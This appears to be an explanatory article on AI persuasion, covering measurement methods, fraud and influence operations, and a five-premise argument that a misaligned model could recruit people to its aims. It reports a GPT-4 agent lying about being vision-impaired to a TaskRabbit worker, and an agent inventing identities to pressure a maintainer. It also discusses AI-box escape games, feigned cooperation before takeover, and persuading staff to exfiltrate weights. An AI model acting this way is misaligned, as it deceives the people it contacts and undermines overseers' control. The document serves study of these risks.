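# Persuasive AI: its use to manipulate people, and the risk that a model pursues its own aims through them

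## What AI persuasion is, and how its effects are measured

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do. Most of it happens through chatbots, programs that hold written conversations using a large language model, which has learned to produce text from a vast amount of human writing. People can use these models to manipulate others for money or political ends. Another concern is that a model working on a task by itself may ask strangers for help and mislead or pressure them into giving it, without anyone's approval.

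Fraud is the clearest case of people misusing the technology. In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger texts the victim, pretending to have the wrong number, spends weeks becoming their friend or lover, and then recommends an investment platform that the scammers control. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked only on making first contact and building trust. That work is mostly typing, which a language model can also do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency, aimed at young men in Indonesia, that combined manual prompting of ChatGPT with an automated chatbot.

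The best-known example of a model talking a stranger into helping it comes from a 2023 test of OpenAI's GPT-4. ARC Evals, the group that ran the test, published the log in *The TaskRabbit example*. The researchers ran GPT-4 as an agent, meaning a model connected to tools that carries out a task over many steps. To get past a CAPTCHA, the picture puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, it hired a worker through the odd-job site TaskRabbit. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal this and should make up an excuse, then told the worker it had a vision impairment. The worker solved the puzzle, but the CAPTCHA had already expired. The researchers did much to bring this about. They told the model to hire a human, supplied a false name, worked the browser by hand, and at one point overwrote the model's text with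 a hint to go back to the worker. AISI's *Incident Report* of 2026 describes an agent that, without such prompting, invented online identities to press a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused.

The worry became widely known in October 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted on X that AI would be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". The post had 4.5 million views when *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reproduced it. Altman did not define the phrase. Taken strictly, superhuman persuasion is ability clearly beyond that of the best human persuaders in several respects, not only in short text chats. Two years later, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Altman said that if the whole world talks to one model, it might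 convince people of something without any intention behind it. The interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that people are pretty hard to persuade.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any influence directed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Under its definitions, rational persuasion uses relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and is open about its goal, so it succeeds only if the person still finds the case convincing after examining it. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, is one form of manipulation.

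*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) illustrates the contrast with two health chatbots, one that offers facts for a well-informed decision and one that uses fear to push a person into a bad one. A chatbot could also use either method to give the same advice. It might recommend a sleeping pill by explaining the trial results and side effects, or by hinting that people who sleep badly die young. The person might buy the pill in both cases, but under these definitions only the second conversation is manipulation.

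Manipulation does not include coercion or nudging. Coercion forcibly narrows a person's choices, as blackmail does. Nudging changes how the choices are presented, for example by putting fruit at eye level in a canteen or ticking the pension box on a form in advance.

The word "deliberately" is hard to apply to a machine, because people don't agree on what a model intends. In practice, Akbulut and colleagues don't need to settle this, because they count manipulative tactics in the text. Altman's accidental case seems to fall outside their definition, since nothing in it aims to change anyone's mind, but an experiment that tracks people's beliefs could still detect it.

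The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, divides the subject differently. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) defines influence as getting people to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not have, and splits it into three capabilities. Deception is strategically misinforming a user, and persuasion is directly convincing a user to adopt a belief or take an action. Relationship-seeking is producing output that encourages the user to treat the model as a social partner, for instance by mirroring emotions. Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as part of persuasion, while Gausen separates the two. The third category is the more useful difference, because a person can become attached to a companion chatbot that never argues for anything, and the attachment may make its later arguments more effective. Gausen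 says the three often occur together, and a romance scam needs all of them. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* also lists imperceptible influence, which is steering users without their awareness for commercial or political ends.

### Two kinds of harm and how researchers measure them

Manipulation can harm a person in two ways. Process harm is the subverting of someone's reasoning, and on Akbulut and colleagues' account every manipulation attempt involves it, including the ones that fail. Outcome harm occurs when the attempt works and leaves the person worse off. Process harm can occur without outcome harm. A victim who sees through a scammer on the third day suffers only process harm, as does a smoker who is persuaded by invented statistics to quit and becomes healthier.

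Laws tend to define manipulation by its outcomes. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. This standard is poorly suited to testing a model before release, because no outcomes exist yet and researchers cannot ethically inflict serious harm to study it. They can reliably observe the model's behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measure both behaviour and outcomes.

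Propensity, a proxy for process harm, is how often a model attempts manipulation under given conditions. In the study, a second language model checked each reply for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. Propensity was the share of replies that contained at least one tactic. It depends heavily on the conditions. One set of instructions told the model to use the tactics in pursuit of a hidden goal, while another gave it the hidden goal but told it not to deceive.

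Efficacy, the proxy for outcome harm, is how much the attempt changes what people believe or do. Akbulut and colleagues found that using manipulative tactics more often did not reliably change more minds. Their term "persuasive" efficacy is apt because a shift in someone's opinion does not show whether honest argument or a trick caused it. A large effect in an experiment is therefore evidence of persuasive power, but is not enough by itself to show manipulation.

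### How a persuasion trial works

Gausen lists five ways to test a model, roughly from cheapest to most expensive: checking whether it refuses requests to influence someone, letting it talk to a simulated user, having experts try to make it misbehave, analysing real users' chat logs, and running randomised trials with human participants. Testers mostly use the first two, which they can repeat regularly. But influence depends on who the user is, how long the exchange lasts and where it takes place. An automated test can find a persuasive-looking argument in a transcript, but it can't show whether the argument would persuade anyone. Gausen calls randomised trials the "gold standard" for measuring effects on people. Akbulut and colleagues found that the model used manipulative tactics more often with simulated participants than with real ones, so simulated users can also distort measurements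 of the model's own behaviour.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical design. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 and were then randomly assigned to talk with a persuader or to have a comparison chat about something neutral. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Participants then rated the policy again. Because assignment was random, the groups should be alike on average in age, politics and stubbornness, and only the conversation differs systematically.

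An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose 1,000 people rate how far they agree that their town should close its centre to cars, and the average is 40 in both halves of the sample. Half of them talk to a chatbot that argues for the closure, the other half to a chatbot that discusses gardening. Afterwards the averages are 52 and 42. The persuaded group moved by 12 points, but people drift a little when they answer the same question twice, and the gardening group moved by 2 without reading a word about cars. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two changes:

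(52 − 40) − (42 − 40) = 10 points

This 10-point effect is an average, so it could mean that everyone moved 10 points more than they would have otherwise, or that a fifth of them moved 50 points more and the rest were unaffected.

The measured effect depends as much on the comparison group as on the persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues compare persuasion with a neutral chat, which gives the whole effect of the conversation. In the trials by Akbulut and colleagues, the comparison group reads information cards that argue for one side, so the result is only what a conversation with a model adds to a one-sided text. If the comparison group in the invented town had read a leaflet that moved it by 7 points, the same chatbot's measured effect would have been 5 points.

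### Reading the numbers

Researchers report effects in several units, and the choice of unit can make the same result look large or small. The simplest unit is points on the scale. To compare trials that use different scales, researchers divide the effect in points by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. If the standard deviation in the invented town is 25 points, the 10-point effect is 10 ÷ 25 = 0.4 standard deviations.

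Results in percentage points usually give the difference in the share of people who hold a view. If everyone above 50 counts as a supporter of the closure, and the answers form a bell curve, about 37% of the gardening group and 53% of the persuaded group are supporters, a gap of 16 percentage points. Some trials report an odds ratio instead. The odds of support are 53 to 47 in the persuaded group and 37 to 63 in the gardening group. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.9, which is easy to misread as nearly double the support.

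*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) measured attitudes to universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It compared one openly persuasive conversation with eight weeks' use of a chatbot that slipped in arguments when the subject allowed.

| Case | Points on the scale | Standard deviations | Percentage points |
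|---|---|---|---|
| Invented town | 10 (scale 0–100) | 0.4 | 16 |
| One open conversation, Velez and colleagues | 0.49 (scale 1–5) | 0.36 | 21 |
| Eight weeks of stealth, Velez and colleagues | 0.05 (scale 1–5) | 0.034 | 1 |

The open conversation has a slightly smaller effect than the invented one when measured in standard deviations, but a larger effect in percentage points. Both figures are correct, because a percentage-point figure depends on how many people were near the cutoff between yes and no, and on where the researchers set it. Velez and colleagues calculated theirs from a single question and counted neutral answers as "no", so a small step from neutral to mild support counts as a change from "no" to "yes".

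Hackenburg and colleagues use "percentage points" to mean points on their 0–100 agreement scale. An effect of 10 in their main results means that average agreement rose by 10 points, not that one person in ten changed sides. They separately report the share of opponents who switched.

Larger samples give more precise estimates. With 500 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval around the invented effect (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about 7 to 13 points. With 25 in each group, it would run from about −4 to 24, so the result would be compatible with the chatbot having no effect.

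### What one short conversation cannot show

A trial of this kind measures the effect on people who are already in the conversation. Tadepalli calls this "easy-mode persuasion", because the participants have volunteered their attention, and outside a study most people would close the window. If only one person in fifty would ever have the conversation about the town centre, an effect of 10 points on those who have it averages 0.2 points across the town.

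Surveys can also understate how persuasive a chatbot is, as Velez and colleagues point out. Participants talk once to an unfamiliar chatbot, whereas in ordinary life people may use the same one for months, come to trust it and tell it a great deal about themselves, and it has many chances to return to a subject.

A rating given minutes after a chat is also weak evidence of how long the change lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again a median of ten months later, and among those who answered, the effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. They take the remaining effect as a sign that participants had not simply been telling researchers what they wanted to hear. This seems fair, since politeness alone is unlikely to last ten months.

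The stakes of real manipulation are harder to reproduce in a study. Akbulut and colleagues asked people to risk a small bonus on made-up investment funds and food supplements, and told them the truth afterwards. No ethics board will let researchers test directly whether someone who gives up a dollar of bonus money would also hand over their savings to a friend of six weeks.

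## Deliberate misuse: the case for alarm and the case that it is overstated

People who are alarmed about the deliberate misuse of persuasive AI start from the cost of labour. Befriending a stranger over six weeks used to require a person's time throughout, and a chatbot can now do it very cheaply. Sceptics reply that the main difficulty is getting people to listen, because most never start. Both sides now largely accept that models are good at changing minds once a conversation is under way.

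### Cheap supply

A skilled persuader can hold only a few conversations at once, speaks one or two languages, and has to sleep and be paid. Campaigners and salespeople therefore save long personal conversations for the people who matter most to them, such as rich donors, and send everyone else leaflets. A model can talk with thousands of people at the same time, in any major language, at any hour, so campaigners and salespeople can afford to give everyone those long conversations. Developers' safeguards may not prevent this. Researchers warn in LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* that even groups with little computing power could train highly persuasive models of their own.

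Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, uses a mathematical model to work out what a government might do with cheaper persuasion. States have long shaped opinion through school curricula, public broadcasting and subsidised media, but these tools are slow and can't target people precisely. In the model, a ruling elite needs half the public's support to enact a policy. Enacting the policy it wants brings a benefit H, and the cost of persuasion rises ever more steeply with the share of people it has to win over. If only the present mattered, the elite would persuade just enough people to reach 50%, and only when that costs less than H.

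Suppose, for illustration, that a policy's value to an elite, H, is 1 and that moving a share x of the public costs 25x². If the policy has 35% support, the elite must win over another 15%, which costs 25 × 0.15² ≈ 0.56, so the campaign is worthwhile. With 25% support, the campaign would cost 25 × 0.25² ≈ 1.56, which is more than the policy is worth. If AI cuts costs to a quarter, this second campaign costs only about 0.39 and becomes worthwhile. The widest gap worth closing grows from 20 points to 40, so the elite could gain from campaigning even for a policy with just over 10% support.

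Kunievsky's less obvious result is that a lone elite that looks ahead, if it intervenes at all, always moves opinion towards an even split. The elite may want the opposite policy next year, and an evenly divided public is the cheapest to swing back. The model describes what rulers would want if persuasion were cheap. It assumes that AI makes persuasion cheap and effective, which the sceptics dispute.

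### A campaign against one person

A fraudster who works on one victim at a time has to choose a target, make contact, build trust and ask for something. A model helps more with some of these stages than with others.

To choose a target, a scammer has to find someone with savings and a reason to reply, which takes a lot of reading. Models can do this reading quickly, and *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) notes that models can guess a person's location and occupation from public posts. First contact was already easy, since anyone can send bulk texts, so a model mainly adds fluency in the victim's language and sensible replies to whoever answers.

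The largest change comes in building trust, the stage that takes the most hours. Suppose a gang sends 100,000 wrong-number texts and one person in a thousand answers warmly. The gang then has 100 friendships to keep up for six weeks. If one worker can manage ten, it needs ten workers, and it will drop anyone who seems to have little money. A chatbot could keep up all 100, which would make even a victim with $500 worth pursuing. The scam compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied put most of their staff on building trust.

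AI changes the request for money less than it changes the other stages of an investment scam. A model can answer the victim's doubts immediately, at any hour, but the gang still needs a fake investment site, accounts to receive the money and a way past the bank's fraud checks.

Fraud is also the best-documented misuse. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises a review in which international experts documented growing criminal use of AI-generated text, audio and images in scams, blackmail and extortion. They found little evidence so far that AI-generated content manipulates people at scale.

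Extremist recruitment follows similar stages. The recruiter looks for people who are lonely or aggrieved, gives them company and an explanation for their troubles, and gradually asks more of them. The researchers in the LSE piece warn, without documenting a case, that unscrupulous groups could use persuasive models to promote radical political or religious ideologies. A model could supply the company and the explanation, but it could only imitate the comrades and meeting place that a movement also offers. Simon and Altay point out that the people most susceptible to misinformation tend to seek it out. That would save a recruiter the work of finding an audience, but it also suggests that many recruits were partly convinced before anyone spoke to them.

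Unlike the chatbots in most studies, criminals and extremists can also lie about anything. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, describes a covert study on Reddit in which researchers' bots posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The study was unethical, and Linch argues that this made it more realistic, since people who misuse AI won't follow research ethics either. Trials with honest chatbots may therefore understate what a dishonest operator could achieve.

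### A campaign against a population

An influence operation is an organised, usually covert effort to shift opinion or behaviour in a population, and states run many of them. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how AI could change them. Its "swarm" is a set of AI-run accounts that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in different voices, and adapt to the reactions they get. The swarm works across several platforms and needs little human supervision.

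The operator starts with false accounts. Older bot networks tended to post the same words at the same times, which is how platforms caught them. Accounts run by a model can each have their own slang, posting hours and profile photo, and can reply when someone challenges them. The network can also map communities and their beliefs, then join the promising ones and stay for months.

Manipulators can also fake consensus. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, which is sensible when the others made up their minds independently. Fifty accounts run by one operator provide no more evidence than one account, but a reader who can't tell that they share an operator will count them as fifty people. Beliefs about other people can be self-fulfilling. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, gives the example of a coup that succeeds because each general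 expects the other generals to back it.

The operator can then tailor the argument to each community, phrase it the way its members talk, and tell different communities different stories to keep them divided. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to test huge numbers of variants and spread whichever get the best response, so no single message has to be brilliant. The University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* likewise suggests that the main risk may be the scale, speed and coordination of AI-generated content.

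Some of the harm doesn't require changing anyone's mind. Schroeder and colleagues describe thousands of personas harassing a journalist or an official, who may leave public life before moderators work out that the critics aren't real. They add that an operator may welcome exposure, because people who hear about a vast fake campaign learn to distrust real accounts as well.

They present these routes to harm as conditional, and the economics are less favourable to manipulators than the price of text suggests. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper about Africa, notes that the low cost of producing political content doesn't establish what a complete campaign costs. Effective operations still depend on networks of people with local roots, so the paper predicts mixed teams of humans and AI more than fully automatic ones. It also warns of a particular danger in divided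 societies, where people trust individuals more than institutions and a model could imitate the voice of "someone like me".

### Whoever controls the assistant

The company behind a widely used AI assistant already has the audience that scammers and propagandists have to find, and its users come with questions and are ready to believe the answers. The company, or a government pressuring it, could have the assistant leave out certain facts or slightly favour one side in millions of conversations. Users would find the pattern hard to notice because each sees only their own conversations. In a passage reprinted in Import AI (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues write that the question is now "how, where, and on whose behalf this capability will be exercised".

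Outsiders may be able to spread propaganda through an AI assistant by planting it in the text used to train the model. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few humans visit. They infer that its main visitors are the programs that collect text for training language models. If the method works, an assistant could repeat the propaganda to people who would never have opened the original sites.

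Control over an assistant could be dangerous even if the assistant never deceived anyone. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that the easiest way to persuade people is to find something that is in their interest and also benefits the persuader. As Democratic leader in the US Senate, Binder's example Lyndon Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as possible trades. He arranged swaps that gave senators the seats they wanted, which left them grateful to him and wary of crossing him. An AI that knew what millions of people wanted could broker far more deals, and its owner could take a share of each. Each person would gain by accepting a deal, and refusing one for fear of the owner's growing power would do almost nothing to limit that power. A search for manipulative tactics would miss all this, because the persuasion would be rational. But it would require people to trust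 an assistant with far more of their affairs than a chat about policy does.

Simon and Altay give reasons to doubt that AI companies will openly sell political parties access to their users. When they wrote, no AI company had said it would let parties send targeted messages through its chatbot. Many countries would restrict the practice by law, and users would probably resent unsolicited political messages. These are much weaker reasons to doubt that a chatbot's owner would quietly slant its answers to users' own questions. Tadepalli's sceptical essay covers direct political and social-media persuasion, but expressly excludes the case of an AI that controls a platform and manipulates its recommendations.

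### Scarce attention

The sceptics' main argument is about attention. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that models can persuade but calls that the "easy" part. Simon argues that getting someone's attention is difficult, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. In 2025, Simon and Sacha Altay had made a broader case, doubting that models were more effective than the best existing messages. By September 2026, Simon accepted that chatbots could beat experienced campaigners in an experiment, so more of the argument now depends on what happens outside experiments.

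Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 using traditional campaign methods. That saving would be useful to a campaign, but it is far smaller than the fall in the cost of producing text. If finding voters and getting them to listen accounts for $90 of the $100, even a chatbot that costs nothing to run saves only the other $10.

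Simon and Altay argue that alarm about AI misinformation is warranted only if three things happen. AI must produce more falsehoods than reliable information, people must see those falsehoods and pay attention to them, and the falsehoods must persuade them. They grant the first step for the sake of argument and call the second the main bottleneck. The internet already holds more false stories than anyone could read, and most go unnoticed. Extra supply would matter only if people wanted more misinformation than they can now get, and Simon and Altay see no sign of that. They also don't think better fakes would make much difference, since an old photograph with a false caption is already enough for people who like the story.

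Tadepalli adds that people in a study, besides volunteering their attention, probably don't hold the belief very strongly, and that they trust the chatbot by default. Tadepalli also argues that every campaign and intelligence agency can use these models, so if the models worked as well outside the laboratory as in it, the results should be visible by now. Tadepalli finds none in the 2026 US midterms or in known foreign operations. This is good evidence against dramatic effects but weaker evidence against small or well-hidden ones, because outsiders can examine only the operations that somebody caught.

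Linch, who is much more worried about the future, largely agrees about the present. Linch observes that companies in persuasion-heavy industries have adopted language models at about the usual rate for office work, and far more slowly than software firms. Adoption would probably be much faster if the models were already as good as professionals at most of the job. Linch estimates that their real-world persuasive ability is between that of an ordinary person and an ordinary professional.

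Older research on election campaigns also found little effect on voters. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, whom Simon and Altay quote, pooled 40 field experiments in 2017 and added nine of their own. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. A later trial showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months and found only small effects on turnout. Candidates, parties and interest groups nevertheless spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 US elections.

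These findings give strong reason to doubt that volume alone will produce results. They apply less well to a long conversation about an issue on which someone has no firm view. They hardly apply to fraud, because a gang may get rich by robbing one person in a thousand, while a campaign that moves so few voters has probably wasted its money.

### Distrust, rivals and earlier panics

People also discount sources they don't know. Simon and Altay say that a poor-quality phone video shared by the BBC will have much more effect than a polished one from an average social-media user, because viewers trust the BBC to have checked it. AI can improve the video but can hardly improve the reputation of the account that posts it. They add that people more often err by disbelieving true news than by believing false news. This distrust is an obstacle for a new account with no followers, but it protects people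 less against a persona that has spent half a year in their gardening group, or a "friend" they have known for six weeks.

If one party has persuasive chatbots, its rivals can have them too. *Language models are persuasive*, an essay that is hopeful about the technology, argues that anyone persuaded in one direction will probably meet persuasion in the other, especially during an election. Whatever led the person to the original belief is also still there after the chat. The essay also considers a worse possibility, that each side races to find facts for its models to cite and invents them when it can't find any.

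Several authors doubt that rival persuaders would cancel each other out. Schroeder and colleagues argue that well-meaning groups can't match malicious swarms, because they won't impersonate people or exploit fears, and because platforms often reward outrage over calm argument. Binder thinks that small advantages might compound, because the best AI would win money and influence that make it better still. Kunievsky adds a second elite to the model and finds that an evenly divided public is easy for a rival to recapture, so each side has a reason to push opinion further towards its own position, where it is harder for the other to overturn. Competition can then make society more or less polarised, depending on the circumstances. A romance scam usually involves no such competition, since nobody is paid to talk the victim out of it.

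Simon and Altay also see the alarm as part of what the psychologist Amy Orben calls a "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics", in which each new medium sets off the same overreaction. Many people credited the consultancy Cambridge Analytica with swinging votes in 2016 through personalised advertising, although the evidence shows that such targeting has small effects at best. Commentators then predicted a "disinformation nightmare" for the 2024 elections, according to Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year*, but a year into the excitement AI had changed the information landscape less than they expected. Such fears spread partly because people commonly believe that others are easier to fool than they are. Simon and Altay think the fears draw attention away from older threats to elections, such as efforts to keep citizens from voting or to intimidate election officials.

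This record is a good reason to demand evidence before believing the next alarm, but it can't settle whether that alarm is wrong. One relevant difference is that AI can answer a person's objections, which a television advertisement or a targeted post can't do.

### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement is factual. The first question is whether people will hold long conversations with a persuasive model when nobody pays them to. In the LSE piece, the researchers concede that the long, information-dense conversations in which models persuade best may be the hardest to bring about in ordinary life. The answer may be different for a stranger's account than for an assistant that someone already uses every day.

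The two sides also disagree about what a real campaign spends its money on. Free AI conversation saves a great deal if most of the money goes on wages for people who write messages, but little if most goes on reaching people, local contacts or moving stolen funds. They also disagree about whether distrust of unknown sources lasts through months of friendly contact, and whether opposing persuaders cancel each other out or the less scrupulous one wins. Tadepalli's argument depends on whether a successful covert operation would leave traces that outsiders could find in polls, election results or the reports that AI companies publish.

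## The case that a model could pursue its own aims through people

In fraud and propaganda, a person decides what the chatbot is for. A separate worry is that a model could end up pursuing an aim that neither its developer nor its user approved. Tadepalli, though sceptical about persuasion outside experiments, suggests that a model that can't yet do much in the world by itself might talk people into acting for it.

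Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. A model comes to pursue something its operators did not approve.
2. It cannot achieve this alone, because it lacks hands, legal standing, money or access.
3. People can supply what it lacks.
4. It can persuade, deceive or pay enough of them.
5. Nobody stops it in time.

The conclusion depends on all five premises, so it can be far less likely than any one of them. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold would be about 33%. At 50% each, it would be about 3%. A low result can be falsely reassuring, though, because if the second premise fails, the model doesn't need anyone's help, which makes it no safer.

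### What each premise needs

The first premise requires only a system that keeps finding ways round obstacles to a result its operators wouldn't have approved. A satnav finds a way round closed roads without wanting to reach the airport. Some people take "pursue" to imply an inner life, and reject the argument because they think a program can't have intentions. Their objection works better against anyone who infers a lasting goal from a single transcript, since one deceptive sentence may show only that the model learned from many stories in which people make excuses.

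*The Problem* (2025), by Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, sets out a much stronger form of the premise, held by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They expect that an AI far better than humans at everything would very likely behave as if it had goals, and that these would very likely be the wrong ones. The argument about persuasion requires only that one agent take one forbidden shortcut, and the agent in AISI's incident did roughly that when it invented identities to pressure a software maintainer.

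How much a model would need to persuade people depends on what they have connected it to. *Attack graphs for AI takeover* (Morgan S, 2026) separates a system's abilities from the equipment it starts with. A model in charge of a large robot army would hardly need to persuade anyone, but one without physical equipment would have to persuade people to do the physical work or hack into machinery that could do it.

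One objection is that a model clever enough to recruit people would be clever enough to manage without them. The second and fourth premises are in tension, since together they require a period when a model can recruit people but can't yet do everything else itself. That period may be short if all the model's abilities improve together. It needn't disappear, though, because much of what people can provide isn't skill. A director's signature or a maintainer's right to accept code counts because other people recognise it, and a model doesn't acquire that authority by becoming cleverer. It could steal or forge some of these things, but it would risk being detected.

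One reader of the essay *slightly super persuasion will do* raises the reverse problem, asking what an AI would do with its power over people if it still couldn't run civilisation without them. Another answers that it would convince everyone that the problem of making AI safe was solved, speed up the deployment of robots that could replace human workers, and then take over. In that scenario, the model depends on people's cooperation until the robots are ready, possibly for years, and somebody could catch it at any point during that time.

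The third premise is less obvious than it looks, because it requires a particular person who has what the model lacks, can be reached by message and is able to hand it over. Gausen describes influence over a person as a weak link in many other risks, including loss of control and the exfiltration of weights, which means copying a model's parameters out of the company that guards them. For example, a model could get around the technical restrictions on an unusual file transfer by persuading an employee who can approve it. This is harder if the transfer needs approval from two employees who don't rely on the same assistant. Gausen's point also applies when a human thief is directing the model, so it should interest people who find the first premise far-fetched.

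How many people are "enough" depends on the aim. Getting past one CAPTCHA took one worker, while running a country would take many. The model doesn't always need to be eloquent. Linch's definition of persuasion excludes payment that takes no skill, but the fourth premise includes it, since a model with money can hire a courier at the usual rate. The model doesn't need to trick people either. Binder treats honest offers that benefit both sides as a lower bound on how persuasive an AI could be.

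An AI would probably need people's trust to get them to do something important. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues on evolutionary grounds that short contact with a party they don't trust shouldn't easily move people to important actions. It also suggests that friends and partners influence people's views far more, so an AI that people spend a lot of time with could have a large effect without superhuman skill. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a source that people have every incentive to believe, rather than a salesman with a pitch, and asks whether they would notice when something it told them was wrong. Neither essay measures anything, and so far models have been much more persuasive in short experimental chats than anyone has seen them be outside experiments.

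The fifth premise gets harder to satisfy with every person the model contacts. Suppose each of them has a 1% chance of reporting it to someone who then acts. With 10 contacts, the chance that at least one makes such a report is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. With 100 contacts it is about 63%, and with 500 it is over 99%. These contacts include people who refuse to help, so if one person in twenty agrees, a model that needs five helpers has to approach about 100 people.

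Morgan S answers that the model could find the best targets among eight billion people and message only a few. Morgan S concedes that this still carries some risk of detection, which is hard to quantify. Helpers who think they are doing paid work for an ordinary firm may also have nothing odd to report. But the 1% figure is invented, and the real one surely depends on the request. Renting a server for a stranger is unremarkable, but most people asked to switch off a safety system would at least mention it to a colleague.

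### The AI-box experiments

Much of the argument goes back to a game that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, played in 2002. People often told him that a dangerous AI would be harmless if its makers sealed it in a computer and let it communicate only by text. He replied that an AI much smarter than humans would talk its keeper into letting it out. They tended to answer that they could just say no.

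To settle this, Yudkowsky played the AI and a doubter played the "gatekeeper" in a private chat lasting at least two hours. Yudkowsky offered to pay $10 if the gatekeeper held out in the first game, in March, and $20 in the second, in July, and he won both.

After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote rules for future ones. The person playing the AI can't offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release the AI doesn't count. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but may resist in any way, including by simply refusing. Both sides keep the conversation secret, because Yudkowsky didn't want onlookers to read the winning argument and decide that it wouldn't have worked on them.

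Yudkowsky later described three more games in the essay *Shut up and do the impossible!*. People had begun offering thousands of dollars as stakes, seemingly more out of curiosity than because they were convinced that no AI could sway them. Yudkowsky won the first game, lost the next two and then stopped. The only hint he gave about his method was that it involved no clever trick.

Three wins in five games suggest that a person who has firmly resolved to say no can still be persuaded through a text channel. A human persuader did it in an evening. But five games with hand-picked opponents and secret transcripts can't provide a useful success rate, and Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The gatekeepers also knew that no actual AI would escape if they gave in.

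The rules matter as much as the results. One gatekeeper had both the power and the right to open the box, so the game took the third premise for granted. The gatekeeper was also barred from consulting friends, which removed the most ordinary way for the fifth premise to fail. Yudkowsky suggested variants with a committee of gatekeepers, or with a gatekeeper who could report secret approaches to the others, but left other people to try them. Other conditions made the AI's task harder. The game banned bribes, gave the AI only hours where a real system might have months, and used a human to play something supposedly much smarter.

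The scenario of an AI confined to a box is also dated, since companies now routinely give agents internet access and tools. An agent that is already online doesn't need to persuade a gatekeeper to let it out, so the concern is now whom it could recruit.

### Social manipulation in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom names six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world, as summarised in *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the chapter. One is social manipulation, which an AI could use to escape human control, win support and steer what people do. The others are strategy, hacking, technological research, making money and improving its own intelligence.

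In Bostrom's sense, an AI has a superpower only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of global civilisation combined. A chatbot that beats champion debaters, or even every politician alive, could fall well short of that. Bostrom's AI doesn't need to start with all six superpowers, because it could use skill at AI research to develop the rest, including social skill.

In the scenario, researchers build an AI that gets better at improving itself until it does most of that work. It then prepares in secret, making a long-term plan, pretending to be nice and escaping from human control if it has to. It acts openly only afterwards. People matter most during the secret stage, when they could still switch the system off and might have things it needs. One member of the reading group suggested in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion that an AI with superhuman social skills could get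 human AI researchers to improve it, and that a lot of money combined with ordinary social skills would probably do as well.

Bostrom bases the first premise on two theses, which *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's central argument, lists separately. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system's abilities largely don't determine its final goals, so a brilliant AI could have a pointless or harmful one. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different final goals lead to similar intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and gathering resources. An AI whose only goal was to win at chess could therefore have a use for money, computers and people willing to help it.

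This shows that the story is coherent, but not how hard it is to manipulate people or whether companies will build systems with goals of this kind. The guide quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who disputed the inference that greater intelligence would bring greater power. Bostrom treats humanity's dominance as the result of a modest gain in brainpower, but Davis pointed out that larger gains earlier in evolution brought no such power. Bostrom also compares the gap between a superintelligence and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse. Davis asked whether it might instead resemble the gap between an elephant and a mouse.

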